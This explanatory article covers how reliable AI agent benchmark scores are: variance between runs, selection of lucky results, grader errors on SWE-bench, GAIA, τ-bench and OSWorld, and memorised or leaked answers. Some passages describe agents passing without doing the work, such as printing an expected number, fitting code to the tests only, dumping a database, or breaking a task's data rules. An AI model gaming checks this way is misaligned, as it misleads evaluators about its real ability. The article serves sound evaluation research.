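pass@k = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*n*) × Σ [C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. On the remaining 37% of tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures. For Devstral 2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, which leaves 27%.

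### Web, office and terminal tasks

Runs vary at least as much on general tasks, where test sets are often smaller. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran web agents three times under identical conditions. With GPT-5-mini, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, and by 6.7 points, or three tasks, on 45 customer-service tasks in business software. With two other models, the gap reached 8.3 points, or four tasks, on 48 WebArena tasks that involve several websites.

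Gaps can be even larger when an agent keeps notes on earlier tasks and uses them in later ones, because one lucky success changes the notes, which affects every later task. On the same 48 tasks, this kind of memory increased GPT-5-mini's gap from 2.1 to 10.4 points. In the file-storage part of EnterpriseOps-Gym, an office benchmark, a different memory system increased another model's gap from 4.7 to 14.1 points. These are among the most extreme results from dozens of comparisons, and memory reduced the variation in some of the others.

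The gap between the best and worst runs also tends to grow with the number of runs. When Ye and colleagues went from three runs to six, the gap for a memory agent on WebArena's shopping tasks rose from 3.2 to 8.0 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 3.1 for ten. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

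*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in office and business software. For four models, taking the best of three attempts at each task gave a score about 8 points higher than a single attempt. The score includes partial credit, so this does not mean that the agents finished 8% more tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares the best of four attempts with their average in 76 configurations. Because the best can never be lower than the average, only the size of the difference is informative. The difference reached 19.4 points for one agent on 45 SWE-bench tasks, and the best also exceeded the average on Terminal-Bench 2.

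Large differences in scores between runs do not always change a ranking. On *Accelerate Bench*, the leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds, but it came first every time because its nearest competitor never scored above 32.1%. The agents in third and fourth place, whose averages differed by 0.6 points, did swap places.

### How much of the error more runs can remove

For an agent with an average success rate of *p*, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is the sum of the variance between tasks, *v*, and the variance between attempts at the same task, *w*:

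*p*(1 − *p*) = *v* + *w*

If tasks succeed or fail independently within a run, the standard deviation between runs on *n* tasks is √(*w*/*n*), so one can calculate *w* from repeated runs.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the calculation is:

1. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226.
2. The standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, or 0.015. Squaring it and multiplying by 500 tasks gives *w* = 0.113.
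3. The rest, *v*, is also 0.113, so about half of the variance comes from runs and half from tasks.

With one run, the standard error for the wider population of tasks is √(0.226/500), or 2.1 points. Five runs reduce it to 1.6 points, and no number of runs can reduce it below √(0.113/500), or 1.5 points. For these 500 tasks alone, the standard error is 1.5 points with one run and approaches zero as runs are added.

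The even split is approximate, as the same calculation gives run shares from 18% to 93% for the twelve configurations, with a median of about half. Much of that spread probably comes from estimating a standard deviation from ten numbers. Wang shows that results for each task give a more accurate estimate than the totals do. One way to use them is the identity *w* = pass@1 − pass^2, which needs at least two attempts at each task.

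Tasks the agent passes about half the time contribute most to *w*, and those it always passes or always fails contribute nothing. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one agent attempted each of 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the observed variation in passing came from the other 16.

### Intraclass correlation

The share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks is called the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

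ICC = *v* / (*v* + *w*)

It equals 1 if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. It equals 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. It is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured variation between runs on GAIA's validation set with 64 attempts at each question. They used a language model as the grader and counted attempts that took more than two minutes as failures, so their scores are not comparable with official ones.

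| GAIA level | GPT-4o with search: score | ICC | GPT-5 with search: score | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

These figures allow the same calculation for a general benchmark. For GPT-5, *w* averages about 0.066 over the 165 questions, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. Its overall score of 55% has a standard error of 3.9 points with one run, and unlimited runs would reduce that only to 3.3. Variation between runs accounts for a smaller share of the variance than in the coding example, but GAIA has fewer questions, so its scores still vary more.

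Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. That rule is too strict, because the ICC depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as on the agent's consistency. At Level 3, GPT-5's ICC is twice GPT-4o's, but its variance between attempts is also about twice as large (0.094 against 0.043), because GPT-4o nearly always failed. An agent that passed every task 95% of the time would have an ICC of zero, although most users would consider it consistent. To judge whether a gain is larger than chance would produce, readers need its standard error, which the ICC can help calculate.

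### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a developer writes ten prompts for the same agent, runs each one once and publishes the highest score. If the prompts are equally good, the scores differ only by chance. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

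This agrees with the repeated runs of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, where the best of ten runs scored 2.6 points above the average. Bjarnason and colleagues also checked whether scores were normally distributed. They found a clear departure from normality in only one of the twelve configurations, though ten runs are too few to detect small departures.

| Equally good variants tried | Excess of the best, standard deviation 1.5 | Excess of the best, standard deviation 2.0 |
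|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 5.0 points |

If the developer compares the best of ten new variants with a single run of the old agent, the expected gain is 2.3 points even when nothing has improved. This false gain rises to 3.1 points with the standard deviation calculated for GPT-5 on GAIA, which is used in the second column of excesses.

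In practice, variants usually differ somewhat in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. On average, the genuine share is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If the true scores of the ten variants also had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best observed score would be about 3.3 points above the average, and half of that lead would disappear when the developer ran the winner again.

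### Selection in published results

During training, developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, which gives them many candidates to choose from. Neighbouring checkpoints are often about equally able, so the one with the highest score may just have been the luckiest. Wang describes a comparison between two models in training that averages the results of five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging raised the difference between the models from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than a single checkpoint gave.

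Leaderboards can reward developers for submitting only their best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers and some companies test several private variants before submitting the best one. In the paper's simulation, a company whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger competitor that submits a single model. The same statistical effect occurs on benchmarks that test agents on fixed tasks. GAIA's official leaderboard counts only the best run, so an agent as variable as GPT-5 in the 64-attempt experiment would score about 1.7 points above its average after five runs.

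Selection can affect reported scores even when it is disclosed. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran each model in two scaffolds and reported the higher score, with a note beside the results. It also compared 95 sources of training tasks, using three attempts at each task on benchmarks with 89 to 100 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the resulting models scored from 0.4% to 10.9%, so the sources clearly differed. But with a standard error of about 1.35 points, the best of 95 equally good sources would score about 3.4 points above their average by chance, so the order among the leading sources is unreliable.

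A few runs may be enough to pick a good result but not to rank agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. When they compared three-run averages, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Yet keeping the best of three programs reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

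That policy works only if someone rejects invalid results first. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven highest-scoring runs, so picking the single best run would have meant picking an invalid one.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A p-value below 0.05 is meaningful for one comparison chosen in advance. If a developer compares ten variants with the old agent and none really differs from it, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 is as high as 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so if the smallest of ten p-values is 0.02, it becomes 0.20.

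Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of the differences reported, so it suits a first screening better than an announcement. The shuffling method that Dong and colleagues applied to leaderboards also accounts for correlations between agents.

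All of these methods require knowing the number of comparisons, including those the developer never published. They also don't correct the size of the gain, so a winner's lead can pass the test and still be larger than the true difference.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much the choice of tasks inflates a leader's score. Their method, a form of bootstrap, works as follows:

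1. Draw a random sample of tasks that is smaller than the benchmark, for example 268 of 500, with repeats allowed.
2. Rank the agents on this sample and note how much higher the winner scored there than on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, average the excess and scale it down to the size of the full benchmark.

The samples are smaller because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, can be unreliable when agents are nearly tied. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, it lowered the leader's score from 69.0% to 65.9%. The correction for the telecom tasks was only 0.2 points because one agent was clearly ahead.

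To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked agents on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. The correction does not account for variation between runs, because it treats the recorded results as fixed.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven call for caution but are not necessarily false, because the previous record was also inflated by being the highest of many scores. Part of the error therefore cancels when one record is subtracted from the next.

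Empirical Bayes methods use the data to estimate how much of the difference between variants is real, and move every score toward the group's average accordingly. Selective inference calculates a confidence interval that accounts for how the winner was chosen, but each selection rule needs its own formula.

A developer who still has access to the agent can avoid most of this by choosing the winner first, then running it again and counting only the new runs toward the published score. This removes the luck of the winning run, but not any advantage from fitting the prompt or the training to these tasks. Removing that advantage requires testing on tasks that played no part in the selection.

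Raoof and colleagues kept five benchmarks out of their development work, so a lead on those five cannot come from picking the luckiest result on the development tasks. Their final model led the strongest earlier open-data model by an average of 6.6 points on the two main benchmarks and 2.8 points on the five others. The size of the 2.8-point lead is uncertain because it depends heavily on one medical benchmark, where the new model was 14.8 points behind. Without that benchmark, the average lead on the other four would have been 7.2 points.

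## Checking whether the grader separates success from failure

More runs reduce random error, but they do not correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten agent benchmarks for faults in their tasks and graders. They found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

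### How wrong verdicts change a gap

Suppose an agent truly completes a share *p* of the tasks. The grader accepts a share *t* of its right results and a share *f* of its wrong ones. The observed score is then

score = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

A perfect grader passes every successful attempt (*t* = 1) and no failed ones (*f* = 0). If a grader instead passes 95% of successes (*t* = 0.95) and 10% of failures (*f* = 0.10), an agent that truly completes 70% of tasks scores 69.5%. This score looks accurate because the false passes and false fails almost cancel out. An agent that truly completes 73% scores 72.05%, so the measured gap between the two agents is 2.55 points instead of 3.

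Rearranging the formula to *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p* shows that the grader multiplies every true gap by *t* − *f*, which is 0.85 here. If *t* and *f* are the same for both agents, and *t* is larger than *f*, the expected gap shrinks but still favors the same agent. The random error hardly changes, so an evaluator would need about 1.4 times as many tasks to detect the smaller gap.

If the grader's error rates differ between agents, agents with the same true success rate can get different scores. Suppose two agents each truly complete 70% of tasks and *t* is 0.95 for both, but *f* is 0.10 for one and 0.17 for the other. They score 69.5% and 71.6%, a difference of 2.1 points. This could happen if the second agent's wrong results look more like right ones, for instance because its code handles exactly the cases the tests cover.

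A difference in *t* has the same effect, but its size depends on the agents' ability in the opposite way:

| True score of both agents | False gap if *f* differs by 0.07 | False gap if *t* differs by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 70% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

False passes, where the grader accepts a wrong result, matter most for weak agents because they produce more wrong results. Among leading agents on a nearly solved benchmark, a small difference in how often the grader rejects each agent's correct results can account for a typical announced gain.

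### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions about task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The questions about outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For answer matching, they include whether an agent could pass by guessing. For test suites, they include whether anyone has verified the tests and measured their quality, for example by how much of the code they run. A check of the final state should accept every valid result and cover anything the agent should have left unchanged. Developers who use a model as the grader should have compared its grades with people's and tested whether it grades the same output consistently.

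A benchmark earns one point for each question it satisfies. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the points as percentages:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 100 | 60 |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 |
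| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 |

These percentages count satisfied questions, so they do not measure how often a grader is wrong. τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified have identical scores in the table, but their graders fail in different ways. GAIA lost points for task validity because it does not specify tool versions or limits on web services, has no standard way to handle errors, and has no program that solves every task automatically.

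### Matching answers

GAIA's grader converts answers to a standard form before comparing them, and this conversion can be too lenient. In the forum discussion *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, a user showed that the grader accepts a sentence with incorrect spacing. GAIA's maintainers replied that this doesn't matter for their questions, whose answers are a few words at most. An agent would still need the right letters in the right order, so the flaw should cause few false passes.

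Wrong stored answers are a larger problem. A July 2026 audit found defects in 27 of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, or 16.4%. *GAIA-Verified*, a corrected edition based on that audit, removes 18 of them and gives the other nine new answers. In most cases, either the web had changed since the annotators wrote the question, or a literal reading of the question led to a different answer from the stored one. Two stored answers contain an article, such as "the", although GAIA instructs agents to leave articles out. The grader does not remove articles, so an agent that follows the instruction fails those questions.

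If all 27 defects caused correct answers to be marked wrong, an agent that answered every question correctly would score 83.6%. Few outsiders have checked the audit, but it documents the evidence for each verdict. It also reveals a weakness in the checklist, on which GAIA had received credit for an environment that does not change over time.

Outsiders can't audit the 300 test questions in the same way because the answers are secret. But the top agent on GAIA's leaderboard scored 93.36%, so it matched all but about 20 of the stored answers. The test set therefore probably has fewer defects than the audit found in the validation set, unless agents often reach the expected answer to a defective question, for instance by finding an archived copy of a web page.

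Some graders only search the agent's reply for the expected text. WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, did this for some tasks, so an agent could pass with a reply that contained the right answer among a lot of irrelevant material. In τ-bench, 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks require a piece of text from the database, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass them by outputting the entire database.

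The same kind of matching can also reject right answers. One WebArena task was to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. An agent correctly listed all five, but the grader recorded a failure. *WebArena Verified*, a later edition, audited all 812 tasks and replaced the text search with comparisons suited to each type of answer. This reduced false failures by about 11% for the one agent tested.

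### Checking the final state

τ-bench's do-nothing result comes from tasks in which the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. These make up 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 of 50, and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that sends empty replies leaves the database unchanged and so passes them all. Its score of 38% was higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.

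A capable agent would earn most of those passes by looking up the booking and refusing the request, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. But the grader also passes an agent that crashed or gave up. A new model that is less likely to make changes could therefore gain on these 19 tasks, and two extra passes would add four points to its score.

Developers have since changed the grading and many of the tasks. τ²-bench has separate checks for the database, what the agent told the customer, the agent's actions, and whether plain-language statements about the conversation are true. A silent agent would fail a check that it explained the refusal, but not every evaluation seems to include one. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes success on τ²-bench as requiring both the right database and true statements about the conversation, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions only an exact database match.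 *MAD-OPD* also notes that the repository now includes more than 75 repairs to airline and retail tasks.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. In seven of those 29, the policy did not determine a single correct action. Two of the seven now have opposite expected outcomes under the same policy clause because their simulated customers have different instructions.

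These repairs do not guarantee that a do-nothing agent now fails the refusal tasks. An evaluator can check this with little effort by running such an agent on the same version of the benchmark and reporting its score alongside the other agents' scores.

OSWorld has a safeguard that τ-bench lacked. About 8% of its tasks are impossible, and the agent has to state that the task is infeasible to pass them. Its other graders still make errors of both kinds. In a review of all 361 tasks in common use, Epoch AI estimated that about 10% had serious errors, and gave these examples:

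- A user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.
- A user wants to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the user never mentioned.
- A user asks for code that calculates an average price. The stored result is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

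OSWorld's graders also check only the state relevant to the task, as Zhu and colleagues note, so they can miss damage elsewhere on the computer.

Websites that change after a benchmark's release cause further false fails. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked, which lowered the agent UI-TARS's score in that section by 28 points. On the full benchmark of 369 tasks, 13 tasks are worth 3.5 points. OSWorld's developers revised most of the tasks and graders in July 2025, but a later review by Epoch AI found that about 10% of tasks still depended on live internet data.

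### An audit of recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such graders are wrong when they record a failure. They reviewed 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks, including the WebArena attempt with the five books. Two language models from different companies judged every attempt, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

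The recorded failure was wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 22%. In 16 of these the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

The rate varied with the type of grader. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong, and on WebArena, 5 of 23 were. On WorkArena, where the grader checks records in business software, none of the 24 was wrong. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 shared attempts, each judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

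An agent with an observed score of 70% fails 30% of the tasks. If 15.3% of those failures were really successes and there were no false passes, its score would be 4.6 points too low and *t* would be about 0.94, close to the value in the first example. Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled only failures, so the audit can't rule out false passes.

The share of failures that are grading errors rises as agents improve, so a share measured on weaker agents doesn't apply to stronger ones. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every solution. An agent that scores 40% fails 60 tasks, and 10 of those failures, or one in six, are grading errors. An agent that scores 85% fails only 15 tasks, and two thirds of those failures are grading errors. Further gains therefore depend increasingly on how an agent happens to handle the defective tasks.

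### Running tests

A wrong patch passed weak tests in a SWE-bench task about seaborn, a Python charting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to points. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from the two lists of coordinates separately and stops with an error if the lists then differ in length. The patch passes because the test deletes both coordinates of the same five points, so the lists stay equal in length. It fails if a point lacks only one coordinate.

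Tests can also require more than the task description specifies. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose, but the task description doesn't mention it. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a fix for three.

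OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 26 they checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. The remaining seven had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions will be unusually common in such a sample, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right about the 82 faulty tasks, at least 16.4% of all 500 tasks are faulty, since this audit did not cover the other 362. The tasks that o3 solved reliably are very unlikely to be impossible, but their tests may accept wrong solutions, so the audit provides much better evidence about false fails than about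 false passes.

OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, yet newer models pass most of them. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which leaves about 22 failed tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. A model can sometimes guess a required name from the project's conventions, or it may have memorized the original fix. Fifteen more passes of this kind would produce a three-point gain without the model getting any better at fixing bugs.

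After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that advice after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. In one review, AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In another, five engineers examined each task, and 249 (34.1%) were identified as broken.

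Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged after examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The remaining 445 received no deeper review, so the true number could be higher, especially if the filter overlooked tests that check too little. On the other hand, reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may expect to find faults. OpenAI reduced this risk by having the engineers judge the tasks before consulting the automated analysis.

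Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro also have low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. So a broken task can raise a score as well as lower it, which helps explain how the best model could reach 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks are broken.

OpenAI's findings should also apply to Terminal-Bench, whose own audit found similar defects. The findings are weaker evidence about tests that developers write specifically for a benchmark, because both SWE benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change. Neither audit measured whether the defects favoured some agents over others.

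### A re-check with stronger tests

Dong, Zhan and Hu, who sorted leaderboards into tiers, addressed that question for the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They used results from SWE-ABS, a project that had re-checked these agents' passing patches with stronger tests. Those tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches.

This implies a much larger *f* than 0.10. For an agent that scores 75%, false passes would account for 13.3 points, leaving a true score of 61.7%. The original tests would have accepted 13.3 of every 38.3 wrong patches, so *f* would be about 0.35. Even with no false fails, a true gap of 3 points would shrink to about 2. The calculation assumes the stronger tests are always right, but some may reject good patches.

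The rejected share ranged from 10.8% for one agent to 23.2% for another, and chance does not explain the differences. In 11 pairs of neighbouring agents, the two scores were inflated by significantly different amounts, and the difference in inflation was larger than the gap between the scores.

Re-scoring the agents with the stronger tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. When Dong, Zhan and Hu instead removed the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs also reversed (95% range 4 to 11). Neighbouring agents are so close that almost any change of this size reorders them, so the reversals are not evidence that the new order is correct.

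Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents could not be separated from the leader. The stronger tests narrowed the leading group to five, but they still could not separate any agent from its nearest neighbour.

The remaining errors, successful runs graded as failures, are harder to measure because benchmarks do not publish them for each agent. Dong, Zhan and Hu could only simulate them. They assumed that the same share of every agent's failed runs, between 5% and 25%, had been graded wrongly. Correcting those grades did not separate any neighbouring pair of agents either.

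### Using a model as the judge

When a task has no short answer or fixed final state, developers often have a language model judge whether the agent succeeded. The model can accept a correct paraphrase that answer matching would reject, but it also makes errors. WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks where the right answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that this error and the loose text matching together inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

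*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated phone environment, compares two graders with human labels on 450 attempts. A judging model alone agreed with the labels on 72% of attempts, with a precision of 0.53 (the share of accepted attempts that were right) and a recall of 0.83 (the share of right attempts that were accepted, which is *t*). The benchmark's own verifier, which adds programmed checks, agreed with the labels on 98% of attempts, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95.

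These figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of the wrong attempts, while the combined verifier accepted less than 1%. A true three-point gap would shrink to about 1.5 points with the judge and to 2.8 with the combined verifier. The comparison covers one judge with one set of instructions, so it does not show that judging models are always this unreliable.

*Back to Basics* (2026) reports much better agreement on web tasks. A judging model and programmed checks reached the same verdict on 93.1% of 3,689 attempts by ten agents. They disagreed on the other 6.9%, which is still more than twice a three-point gain. If the disagreements are balanced, both graders give an agent nearly the same score, but if the judge is more lenient in almost all of them, it will score the agent several points higher.

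A judging model may also be inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official graders of several agent benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, the judging model changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. The changed verdicts add random error even if the agent does the same thing in every run.

Replacing the judge with a program does not guarantee better grading. *Veritas* also checked Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of computer work with a separate grading program for each task. Of the 82 programs, 27 accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. One of them graded a list of genes whose activity differs between samples, but did not penalize genes that did not belong on the list.

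A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. Dong, Ma and colleagues had their two judging models review the failed attempts again without the screenshots. The number of false fails they detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. Some errors are easy to miss even with screenshots. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert checked 30 web attempts that had seemed successful and rejected eight. In one of those eight, the agent was supposed to find a product illustrated by a desktop screenshot but chose one illustrated by a phone screenshot.

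Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to evaluate a judge. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) found that judges with similar overall accuracy can differ in whether they accept or reject too many attempts, and that changing a judge's underlying model can shift that balance. A company that scores its old agent with last year's judge and its new agent with this year's may report a gain that comes from a more lenient judge. The same version of the judge should score both agents' saved attempts, preferably more than once.

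### When shared defects leave the order intact

Faulty tasks can make scores wrong but leave the ranking right, because every agent faces the same tasks. According to the formula, this holds if *t* and *f* are the same for both agents. It also holds for tasks where the grader rejects every solution, because both agents fail them. If 16.4% of tasks are of this kind, a gap of 3 points on the full benchmark corresponds to 3.6 points on the remaining tasks.

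There is good evidence that grading errors cancel out in comparisons between agents whose scores are far apart. Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised some scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged. The case is much weaker for agents a few points apart, because the share of false passes on SWE-bench Verified varies between agents by more than many of the gaps on its leaderboard.

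In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for defects. It reported major problems in 25.7% of all the tasks and 20.6% of those in agent and tool-use benchmarks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and changed the rankings of models.

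The automated audit is useful for finding suspicious tasks, but its totals are uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 21 problems that the maintainers had identified independently. The audit had found 14 of them. Only 58% of its findings matched a known problem, though some of the others were real defects that the maintainers had missed. The changes in ranking are not strong evidence against the reply, since random deletions can also reorder agents with similar scores.

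The grader is more likely to make the same errors on both agents when they are similar, such as two versions of a model that run in the same scaffold and answer in the same format. Its errors are more likely to differ when one agent writes longer answers, refuses more often, or was tuned by its developer on the benchmark's public tasks. Such differences may account for a gain of three points, but usually not for a gain of 15.

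An evaluator with access to the trajectories can test this directly on the tasks where the agents' results differ. In the earlier example with 165 tasks, agent B led agent A by five because it alone solved 12 tasks and A alone solved seven. If three of B's 12 passes are false and the other verdicts are right, the lead falls to two tasks. A reviewer would need to read both agents' attempts at these 19 tasks, ideally without knowing which agent produced which. This would miss tasks where both agents received the same verdict but only one deserved it, so it would help to also review a random sample of the 116 shared passes and the 30 shared failures.

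## Checking for leaked answers and shortcuts

An agent can hand in a correct result that it copied from somewhere. The grader is right to accept it, and stronger tests would accept it too, but the pass is poor evidence of the ability that the task should test. Agents get undeserved passes of this kind in three ways:

- The model saw the benchmark's tasks or answers in training and reproduces part of them.
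- The agent finds the answer while it works, for instance on a web page or in files left on the test machine.
- The agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the work, such as writing a program that prints the expected number instead of calculating it.

Contamination is exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers, either in training or during the task. Agents with web access are especially prone to the second kind, because a search for the facts in a GAIA question can also turn up a copy of the benchmark, a paper that quotes the question or a forum thread about it. Filtering the data before training starts doesn't prevent this, since an agent with a browser can reach anything posted later.

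### OpenAI's memorisation probe

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes come from public software projects. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI looked for faulty tests and for signs that models had learned these fixes in training. It had first noticed the latter problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter by name and placed it in Django version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was new in 4.1).

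OpenAI then probed three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It repeated the following procedure for every task in the benchmark:

1. A fourth model, GPT-5, received the task's identifier, its description, the original fix and the tests.
2. GPT-5 questioned the target model over 15 turns. It could change its questions and the target's instructions, and could write the opening words of the target's reply.
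3. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new, task-specific information the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the information away. OpenAI's staff read the examples that it published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini received only a task's identifier and gave the substance of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.

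Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The fix in that task was to delete those lines, so every agent's starting copy of the project still contains them. This shows that Opus had memorised part of the project's code, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had memorised the fix.

The probe shows that each model had seen some of the benchmark's material. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so readers can't tell how much each model had seen or whether one had seen more than another. The probe also differs from a normal run, in which the agent gets no identifier and nobody coaxes it to remember. A model might recite a fix under questioning but not use it when working on the task, or use a remembered detail that it never reveals under questioning. OpenAI also left out reasoning models, the kind that companies usually announce.

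### What 31 tasks are worth

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 passes are worth 6.2 points. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose 6.0 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Passes of this kind could in principle account for an improvement of that size.

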